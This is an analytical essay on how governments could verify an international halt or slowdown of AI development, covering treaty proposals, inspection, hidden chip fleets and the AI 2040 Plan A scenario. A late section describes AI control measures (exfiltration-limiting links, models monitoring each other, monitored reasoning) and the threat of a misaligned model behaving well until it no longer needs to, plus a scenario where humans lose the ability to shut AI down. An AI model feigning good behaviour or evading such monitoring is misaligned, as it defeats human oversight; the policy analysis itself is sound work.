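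AI systems that do research could push the rate up again. In the usual model, as Epoch AI's author describes it, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems doing research improve themselves faster and faster on the same hardware, whereas their progress slows down if r is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. The author expects the need for large training runs to limit progress, but still gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would rise 100,000-fold in a year once AI research is automated. That would take a capped training run far beyond the 500-fold gain in the example.

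Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, because nobody could then prove to a rival government that every copy had been deleted.

### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict four kinds of work: methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored buildings, the design of better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. An international office would classify each activity as controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, or banned research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications would remain legal. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

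The boundary would be hard to draw because protein models and chat models use many of the same training algorithms. A biologist could make a banned discovery by accident, so each country would have to provide a secure way to report and contain such discoveries. Officials would still have to decide when an improvement was large enough to restrict, and Scher's later paper on verification doesn't address that question.

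The number of people to watch is more manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge.

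Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that countries obey such restrictions:

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small projects leave few traces |
| Declared AI organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must already know the organisation |
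| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, monitoring what models are asked to do | Hidden chips escape, and much of the technology is unfinished |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing or containing models that can do AI research, protecting algorithms and data | Small pieces of knowledge are hard to secure |

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against hidden projects. One model for rewarding informants is the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated tools that read code and monitor inference, and call in a human only when something looks wrong. He also rates reviews of training code highly, because they could keep a covert project from using its discoveries on the large,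 monitored clusters.

The ranking is Scher's informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, and some of his precedents are discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no member has demanded one. American intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable. Secret data centres worry him most. A hidden project currently needs chips and skilled people, who may reveal it. Once AI systems could do the research, the project would need only chips, so interviews and whistleblowers would be much less useful.

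### Foreign inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that governments rely on human inspectors instead of waiting for new technology. Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff, inspect the hardware and use AI systems to search the records for violations. The commentary credits the premise to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety.

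According to the commentary, most of the necessary records already exist, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they involve research on new capabilities. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or stop agents from starting training runs. They could also allow further training in medicine or safety but forbid it for general skills, a difference that a power meter or network tap could hardly detect.

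The obvious objection is that the inspectors would see valuable trade secrets. AI Frontiers answers that governments can steal them anyway. Employees move between companies, share breakthroughs on internal message boards and may be open to bribery or coercion, and hackers can get in through software or the hardware supply chain. That may be true of American companies today, but it is a poor argument to put to a government that hopes to improve its security. A foreign inspector who reads the code every day would also learn more than a spy who occasionally steals a file.

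Joint inspection looks much stronger against large training runs than against small discoveries. A run on tens of thousands of chips would be hard to hide from inspectors with access to the logs and the building. A researcher who devises a better algorithm at home and tests it on eight rented chips may leave no trace in the company's records. The commentary compares the inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted each other's nuclear warheads, but it is easier to agree on a warhead count than on whether a code change is forbidden research. Hidden laboratories would also remain a problem, and the commentary relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use to find them. It says joint inspection could be enough for "many years of delay", but gives no calculation to support this.

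### Should new methods be secret or public?

MIRI's draft would treat dangerous AI methods much as American law treats bomb designs. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out alone. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

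The opposite policy would be to publish new methods so that nobody gains a hidden lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) has figures relevant to both policies. Improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, partly because developers keep some methods secret.

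These figures give a good reason for secrecy. If the most efficient developer published everything, the least efficient group might immediately make efficiency gains that would otherwise take nearly four years, assuming efficiency triples each year. Groups with few chips would gain the most, and they are also the hardest to find.

But when methods are secret, the same compute limit lets some developers do more than others. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the most efficient developer could build a model that would take the least efficient one 6 × 10²⁵. Other governments wouldn't know how large the gap was, so they couldn't tell whether the limit was still low enough. If developers published their methods, everyone would see how far these had advanced, and no country could save up secret improvements for when the halt ended.

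Which policy is safer depends on whether one fears a rival government or a small group more. A rival government with its own experts, and perhaps its own spies, would gain relatively little from publication, while a small group would gain a lot. Whole-Lab Inspection offers a compromise in which the two leading governments see each other's methods but keep them from the public. Neither secrecy nor inspection can restrict methods that are already public.

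### Free inquiry and surveillance

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". A more efficient training method would save electricity and let a university or hospital build models it can't afford now, and the ban would prevent these benefits along with the danger. They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it.

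They answer the charge of suppressing science partly by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Those biologists could name the experiments in advance, but AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea will make training cheaper until they test it. Scher admits that predicting the consequences of research is inherently difficult. Safety research has the same problem, because work that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. AI Frontiers would allow such work if the gain in general capability was small, and inspectors would have to measure that gain.

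The checks would also give governments new ways to watch people. MIRI's draft would let officials interview researchers and track their employment, and Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on work devices. He warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He suggests having automated reviews report only suspected violations and having researchers' own governments oversee their interviews. He also notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

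Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more than restraining research would, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is near, and it doesn't justify any particular measure. Protected channels for whistleblowers intrude very little, and governments could set them up before a halt began. Governments could much more easily use lie detectors and keystroke logs against their critics, particularly where courts can't stop them.

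## How long would a halt hold against a hidden project?

A covert project is a hidden effort to train forbidden AI during a halt. Governments don't have to make such a project impossible, but they do have to find and stop it before it produces something dangerous. A halt therefore holds as long as:

time to build > time to detect + time to stop

### Breakout time

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb once it decided to build one. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran wanted to raise it from two or three months to at least a year, so that inspectors would have time to notice and other governments would have time to respond. They capped the number of Iran's centrifuges and the size and purity of its enriched uranium stockpile.

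The purity cap mattered because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Natural uranium is 0.7% fissile isotope and a bomb needs about 90%, but a country that has reached 4% has already done around 70% of the work. Some supporters of an AI pause similarly argue for setting the permitted level well below the dangerous one, so that a cheater would have more left to do.

The comparison with uranium is misleading about computation, because in AI most of the computation comes late. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP and the halt permits models of 10²⁷. A cheater who starts from a permitted model and can reuse all the computation that went into it still has 90% of the total left to do. Lowering the permitted level to 10²⁶ would only raise that to 99%.

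A high permitted level is risky mainly for other reasons. Permitted models can help a hidden team write code and look for better methods, and stronger models help more. Also, nobody knows how much training computation is dangerous. If the dangerous level turned out to be 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheater starting from a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would have half the computation left to do, compared with 95% for one starting from 10²⁶.

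A government could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Together they could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the lower estimate for GPT-6 Astra, in a week, although reorganising them for a single run would take longer. Scher and colleagues, whose proposal would keep the chips, are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough to prevent this. Other governments would at least know about an open breakout from the start, whereas a covert project could run for years before anyone found it.

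### What 100,000 hidden chips could do

A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the fleet could repeat that run in under five months. It would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

Smugglers have already moved more hardware than that. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000. The United States doesn't know where many of these chips are, so in a halt it would rely on China to declare them.

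A hidden fleet of 100,000 chips would be about 0.5% of the world's stock at the start of 2027 and 0.05% at the start of 2029. These estimates rest on the AI Futures Project's scenario. *AI 2040* assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the stock grows tenfold every two years, as in the forecasts that Barnett and colleagues cited, there would be about 20 million at the start of 2027. That 2027 figure is calculated back from a scenario, not counted, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

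Over several years, some of the hidden chips would break and the project's methods would improve. The table shows the total training the fleet could do, measured by how much computation the same work would take with today's methods. The 9% annual failure rate comes from Meta's experience with Llama 3. Some critics of the scenario expect losses closer to 30% a year, which would destroy five chips in six after five years.

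| Assumptions for 100,000 chips | 1 year (10²⁷ FLOP) | 5 years (10²⁷ FLOP) | 10 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, same methods | 1.3 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 9% fail each year, same methods | 1.2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 30% fail each year, same methods | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 9% fail, methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 1.5 | 16 | 90 |
| 9% fail, methods improve 3-fold a year | 2.2 | 200 | 30,000 |

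Training a model with ten times as much computation as Astra would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If 30% of the chips failed each year and methods did not improve, the fleet's total would level off at about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, short of what the model needs. But even a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in methods would more than offset those losses. Chip failures can therefore protect a halt only if research has almost stopped.

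The results are proportional to the number of chips, so 10,000 chips would do a tenth as much and a million would do ten times as much. These figures overstate what a cheater could do, because they are calculated as if every chip were used on the final model. Real developers also use a lot of computation for experiments, many of which fail.

It is also hard to say how far training methods could improve. One common estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as one H100, though this could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. At that rate, a brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, the same as MIRI's limit. No known training method is nearly as efficient as human learning. If somebody found one that was, searching for large hidden fleets of chips would no longer protect anyone.

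### The covert-project model in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040: Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but AI keeps improving under joint supervision for much of that time. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much China could gain by cheating.

It assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement, and that both governments act competently. China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median hidden amount is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. In the branch of the story where China cheats, the project has about 500,000, a third of the median.

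*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5%. That is just above the top of the supplement's interval, so it is better read as a pessimistic case than a best guess. Alexander reports that such a project would take "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly report that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

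The gap in hardware explains most of the delay. At the start of 2029, about 100 million of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, so a covert project with 500,000 has about 0.5% as much computing power for that work. One reader worked out from the dates in the cheating branch that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for work that would otherwise take about one. The authors answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it.

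The formula used earlier for the hardwired pause gives a rough check on this. With unchanged methods, 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do the work that 100 million chips do in one. If the project's methods improve 1.4-fold each year, it would need between 12 and 13 years, close to the scenario's result. With threefold yearly improvement, it would need about five. With the median fleet of 1.5 million chips and 1.4-fold yearly improvement, it would need between nine and ten.

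The hardwired pause looked much shorter against 100,000 hidden chips because that example assumed a clearly more dangerous model would take only 400,000 chip-years of computation. The scenario's last year before superintelligence takes about 250 times as much. So whether a halt would hold for a few years or for more than a decade depends largely on how much more computation dangerous models would take than today's. Nobody has measured that amount, and AI that is dangerous without being superintelligent would presumably take less computation than superintelligence.

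Better algorithms would be a larger problem for Plan A than for a full halt, because Plan A makes AI research public. A covert project would get the new algorithms but not the new chips, so the scenario's regulators restrict work on better algorithms and try to make most progress come from larger training runs. The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI can take over coding at the leading companies. One author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after that point, and less worrying if it began earlier.

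The follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls the model the team's best guess, says that team members had different intuitions about it, and asks for more research on how to prevent, deter and detect covert projects. The interval for the hidden share alone covers a factor of 14. The team is also less sure that anyone would find the project with today's methods than with the tools the scenario expects by 2040, which include reliable lie detectors.

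In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the two governments would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations of computing power. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems do not exist yet. If the count of existing chips is wrong, the estimate of how many are hidden is wrong too. That estimate also assumes a competent American government, and a less competent one would probably miss more than 1.4%.

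### Would intelligence services notice?

With cooling, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, and 500,000 draw about 700 megawatts, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips need less power for the same work. An analyst looking at satellite images might well find the building but not know its purpose, since a forbidden data centre looks much like a permitted one.

Governments already watch each other's AI work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says the United States has monitored Chinese progress closely, probably since 2015, and assumes China does the same. But following a rival's general progress is easier than accounting for its chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and use their own means of monitoring AI computing power, which suggests their present ones are not good enough.

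Earlier weapons programmes give some idea of how long detection can take. Syria worked on a secret reactor for about six years before Israel bombed it in 2007. International inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites when it began a secret enrichment programme in the early 1980s, but they uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had biological weapons, but learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, about 15 years after it began.

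Intelligence agencies can also wrongly conclude that a programme exists. In 2003 the American and British governments went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. After that, other governments may want stronger proof before they act against a suspected data centre, which would give a real covert project more time.

Insiders are the hardest source to put a number on, because two defensible assumptions about how often they expose a project give nearly opposite answers. If a covert project employs 500 people for ten years, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is over 99%. The Soviet programme employed around 30,000 people at its peak and had one decisive defector in 15 years, which is a rate of about one in 450,000 per person per year. At that rate, the chance of anyone exposing the covert project in ten years would be about 1%. The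 comparison is rough, because most of the Soviet staff knew only part of the programme.

Slower projects are also easier to catch, because there is more time to find them:

| Chance of detection each year | Undetected after 4 years | Undetected after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 60% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% |
| 30% | 24% | 3% |

One reader of the scenario estimated that espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project in a world that had also dismantled its chip factories. Spread evenly over ten years, 70% is about 11% a year. A project that needed only four years would then have more than a 60% chance of finishing undetected. Detection in the final months might come too late, so the chance of catching the project in time is lower still.

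The chance of being caught also affects whether a government starts a hidden project at all. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain whatever the outcome by signing Plan A and then cheating, because the agreement would slow the United States. The reader concludes that the chance of a covert project is much higher than 10%. Others think that governments frightened enough to accept such an agreement would be too frightened to cheat. They may be right, but in simple two-player models each side still gains an advantage from AI slightly stronger than the agreement permits. Greater fear would lead the two governments to agree on a lower limit, but either could still gain by exceeding it. If cheating is tempting at every limit, a halt depends on a high chance of detection or on governments that keep their word even when they could gain by breaking it.

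### Does a hidden project matter more if everyone else has stopped?

Scher and colleagues would stop everyone's AI development at a low level, but they don't calculate how long the halt would hold. They hope it could last decades if necessary but admit that a halt that long may not be practical. They name covert state-backed projects inside the agreement as one of two main threats. World leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk that such a project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

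A government with access to the weights of existing models could start a covert project from those, so MIRI's low limit would not push the project back to models of 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would stop anyone from openly training a better model that the project could start from. Governments could also destroy the weights of the strongest models, but a covert project could still use the best models that anyone had already downloaded.

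Kokotajlo and his co-authors worry that a halt would leave a covert project with no competition. One of them imagines 2040, when governments have dismantled chip production and negotiations over how to restart AI safely are dragging on. A hidden group with 100,000 chips has made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research. In Plan A, the same group would be far behind the open projects and would gain little.

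An example with the same fleet in both worlds shows what each side is worried about. Suppose that the strongest open model today took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a covert project has 100,000 chips that never fail. In a halted world, its methods improve 1.2-fold a year because it has to do its own research. In a world that moves on slowly, published research improves everyone's methods 1.5-fold a year, and the largest open training run doubles each year. After ten years, a year-long run by the covert project compares with the open frontier as follows:

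| | Halted world | Slowly moving world |
|---|---|---|
| Covert run, in today's FLOP | 8 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Strongest open run, in today's FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Covert project's position | 16 times ahead | 400 times behind |

The covert project has nine times as much effective computation under Plan A, where AI development continues slowly, as under a halt. However, it is far behind under Plan A and leads under a halt. If the danger is that China or the United States will dominate the other, the project's relative position matters more, which favours Plan A. The halt is favoured if the danger is that the project loses control of its AI or uses it to make an unstoppable weapon, because those risks depend more on how capable the AI is.

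Strong open AI could help the rest of the world defend itself, if it was itself under control. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour the attacker, and point out that defence may lag at first even where it eventually wins. For example, a frontier 400 times ahead is little help against a pathogen if vaccines still take months to make.

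Critics of Plan A also argue that a covert AI could do less harm in a halted world. To threaten a major power, it would probably need factories, robots and many more chips, and building them would be easy to notice in a world that had few of them. Under Plan A, huge data centres and a robot workforce would already exist, and a government with a secretly trained AI might be able to take over some of them. Tom Davidson, whose criticism the follow-up post reports, calls the extra computing power "dry tinder". Regulators would keep it away from dangerous research, but a government could redirect it quickly if the rules broke down. At the 2029 level of 200 million H100-equivalents, the world's chips could in principle perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount needed for a model ten times Astra, in less than a day.

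The follow-up post suggests a version of Plan A that would limit computing power more and algorithms less. This would reduce the dry tinder and be easier to enforce, but it would also give up some of the hardware lead that is supposed to keep a covert project harmless. When a reader proposed dismantling the chip supply chain altogether, one of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, and that the answer wasn't obvious even with the team's models of AI progress and hidden sites.

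## What does a complete path look like when it is written out year by year?

The estimates of China's hidden chips come from a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan is probably the most detailed published account of how governments could delay superintelligence, in this case until 2040. Thomas Larsen led the work and wrote it with Kokotajlo and four others. Its subtitle, which the AI Futures Project repeats in its announcement, *AI 2040*, is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

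### A policy written as a story

Larsen and his co-authors think that when somebody tries to describe in detail how an AI policy proposal would succeed, most proposals turn out to be messier, or less likely to work, than their supporters had admitted. They call this test "scenario scrutiny", according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario by a Japanese AI consultant. For example, it is easy to write that two governments will verify each other's compliance, but someone who narrates the first twelve months must decide which companies declare their chips first, how small an owner must be to be left out of the count, and what happens to chips that nobody can trace.

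In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, including adopting Plan A, because those are the decisions the authors recommend. Everyone else is supposed to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them, so what happens after the plan is adopted is the authors' prediction. The story therefore tests whether the plan would work if a president adopted it, but not whether a president would adopt it.

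The starting date is also a choice. When the team began, Larsen thought there was about a 50% chance that, without a deal, AI research would be fully automated by 2030. Kokotajlo's median estimate is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. If he is right, a deal signed in 2029 would come after the point when the team thinks hidden projects become much more dangerous.

A story like this can only expose problems its authors think of, so the team published it and asked for objections. This only works if people read the details, but thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects that most people who discuss it won't and will reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring chips.

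### From alarm to agreement, 2027–2029

In the 2027 chapter, Americans work alongside AI agents, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. In 2028, AI is the main election issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. A series of alarming new models convinces officials that they are losing control, but analysts keep warning that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it.

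In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a joint regime to China. China accepts. Its leaders have been arguing about the same dangers, including social disruption and loss of control of the AI, and they also fear what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first. Scott Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that the losing side benefits from an enforced tie.

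The first year of the deal relies on crude measures. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (about $100 million worth) publicly declare their purchases, and chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales. Analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres. By the end of the year the two governments have accounted for every owner with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Roughly 1% of the chips sold can't be traced to a final location. Inspectors find half of these using satellite images, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

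That threshold is 175 times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft. An owner just below it could perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, 36 times what MIRI would allow in a training run. Plan A can accept this because it aims to stop runaway AI development at the frontier and doesn't try to prevent people from training models comparable to GPT-4.

For that first year, though, Plan A halts all new training runs. Companies keep running their existing models, while technicians install devices in both countries' data centres to confirm that nobody is training. Other countries join, and by the end of 2029 most of the world belongs to a group called the Consortium.

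### Controlled growth, 2030–2035

Training restarts in 2030 under four principles. First, the Consortium slows down whenever it lacks high confidence in safety. Second, companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private. Third, the technology spreads to many companies and countries, which Kokotajlo expects to happen because the slower pace and open research let laggards catch up. Fourth, progress should be reversible. Regulators therefore hold back better algorithms, which can't be recalled once they spread, and let capability grow mainly through larger training runs, which rely on data centres that a government can switch off.

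Each country supervises its own companies while the others watch, with no world regulator. The countries raise the permitted level of capability together and at the same rate. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

It is a strange sort of slowdown, because the economy grows faster than any economy in history. AI systems and robots do about 20% of all work in 2032, weighted by its value, and about 85% in 2035. The American government charges companies for permits to run chips and robots, and pays most of the money to its adult citizens as a "citizen's dividend". The published accounts give different figures:

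| | Hamamoto, October 2026 | Accounts from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | About 50% in 2032 | About 85% a year by 2032–33 |
| Share of people in work | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 | 8% of Americans in 2036–37 |
| Dividend per American adult | $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million in 2035 | $25,000 in 2033, $1.6 million in 2035 |

The growth and employment figures in the last column come from Rodriguez and Cox, and the dividend comes from Alexander. The team has revised the scenario several times since July, which may explain some of the differences, and the employment figures may not measure the same thing. All these numbers come from the authors' own economic model. They say they are uncertain about them and are confident only that AI would transform the economy. The dollar amounts also assume that machine-made goods become very cheap while land becomes more expensive. People outside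 the United States would get far less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors call this a political concession and don't claim it is fair.

Fast growth creates a new arms race. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years. The governments therefore use tradable permits for computing power to cap growth at one doubling a year, and keep the fastest-growing industries inside special zones that all parties can inspect.

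In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, 300 times the number at the start of 2029. Running and cooling 60 billion of today's H100s would take about 84 terawatts, roughly four times all the energy people now use. The scenario therefore requires far more efficient chips or a far larger power supply, and probably both.

So much computing power would be very dangerous if the deal collapsed, so the authors propose a safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them first so that the United States can't use them. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. A government that defected would therefore lose its own chips, and the attacks would target data centres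 rather than cities.

### The pause and the handover, 2035–2040

In 2035 AI matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field. The Consortium then stops making it more capable and spends the next five years on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want.

The researchers need help from AI systems that they can't yet trust, so at first they rely on control, which means limiting the harm an AI could do even if it wanted to. The data centres have such slow connections to the outside that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search everyone for storage devices on the way out. Models from rival companies and countries monitor one another and report anything suspicious to a person. The researchers build some misaligned models in isolation to see what they do. They also keep the AI systems' written reasoning readable and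 monitor it, which is easier when nobody is racing. Alexander says they stop where they do because none of this would hold a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo thinks ten years would probably be too short if people did all the research themselves. He considers success plausible within a few years if a billion trustworthy AI researchers worked at a hundred times human speed. He emphasises that a misaligned model that understands its situation may behave well until it no longer needs to, so engineers can't rely on releasing it, watching what goes wrong and fixing the fault, as they do with most software. If researchers have not solved the problem by 2040, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

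In the story they do solve it, "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time". From 2040 governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected or party leaders still make policy. People hand over more and more institutions until they could no longer shut the systems down, and the AI systems then begin to advance carefully to superintelligence. Alexander says this starts so soon mainly for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems ask for that long. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* observes that the authors seem careful never to say the handover would be wise.

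### What the authors expect to happen

Five of the authors separately estimated how likely the United States is to take each of several paths. One of them, Eli Lifland, also estimated how each would turn out if the government attempted it from early 2029:

| Path | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
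| Plan B: sabotage of Chinese AI, with the lead spent on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The Plan B figure is for the version with physical attacks. Rodriguez and Cox give a slightly higher range, 5–20%, for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that he had already changed his own estimate of Plan A's chances. Even if governments adopt it, he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15%, and he compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

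Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Multiplying his 42% by the authors' 3–15% gives a 1–6% chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future. The case for working on Plan A rests on how much better its expected outcomes are than those of the other plans. By Lifland's figures, each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A adds about half a point to the chance of avoiding a takeover.

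Nobody has tested these judgements, and the five people who made them are hardly independent, since they wrote a book-length plan together. The stories behind the other rows are more informative than the numbers. In Plan C, the president also spends a year seeking a deal with China, but the talks fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Such inspections are also out of the question in Plan B, and by 2031 the president has to choose between trusting the AI systems and escalating toward war. In these stories, the difference between the good path and the mediocre ones is largely whether the United States admits the inspectors, and the rules of the exercise settle that decision in advance.

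### Why delay superintelligence instead of forbidding it?

Plan A has an end date because it assumes that no deal can last. Alexander cites two precedents. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 agreement with Iran survived barely two years. If governments did nothing during a pause, they would be back in the race when it ended. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, adds that relations between the great powers might be worse by then.

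Suppose that a deal signed in 2029 has the same chance of collapsing every year. The chance that it survives is:

| Chance of collapse each year | Still in force in 2040 | Still in force after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 28% |
| 10% | 31% | 7% |

On these assumptions a shorter plan is clearly safer, but Plan A isn't very safe either, because its deal also has to last eleven years. The risk may not be steady, though. An agreement that survives its first few years can become routine, with a staff, a budget and officials whose careers depend on it, and the later years would then be less risky than the first.

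Alexander gives other reasons not to wait too long. A hidden project would eventually succeed, and dangerous training may one day fit on hardware too small to inspect. Governments could prevent that only with measures that he thinks would look authoritarian or hold back the whole economy. He also makes a point that the main text leaves out. Work on alignment reduces the risk from AI over time, but the risks that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keep accumulating. He guesses that it will be decades before the two are equal and further delay does harm.

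These arguments depend on alignment being hard but solvable in about a decade with a lot of help from AI. If it takes fifty years, Plan A's schedule doesn't work, and the right to extend the pause becomes the most important clause in the deal. But by 2035, the Consortium would find a pause much harder to hold than in 2029, because expert-level AI would be widespread and there would be 300 times as many chips.

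### A long shutdown, or fewer chips

Plan S, "Shut it all down", is the team's version of a long halt, in which governments stop progress at the frontier for at least a few years and possibly indefinitely. Lifland's estimates leave out Plan S. In a forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one author said he wrote the mini-scenarios, including Plan S, in less detail and without definite outcomes. He also said that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

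That concession means the team has not written out a scenario for a shutdown, the most serious competitor to Plan A. Readers know what goes wrong in Plan A in 2034, but they have nothing comparable for the fifth or fifteenth year of a shutdown. Such a scenario would have to show who keeps paying the inspectors after the fear has faded, and what governments do when an economy is failing and one more generation of AI seems likely to save it.

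A complete path would also have to show what people do with the extra decades. One forum reader suggested raising human intelligence. He suspected we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, in which case the decision about superintelligence should be left to cleverer people later. The author replied that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. He thought other changes could help as much, including better public debate, reliable lie detectors and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. He also doubted that most of the world would adopt such enhancement within sixty years, even under a strict global ban on AI.

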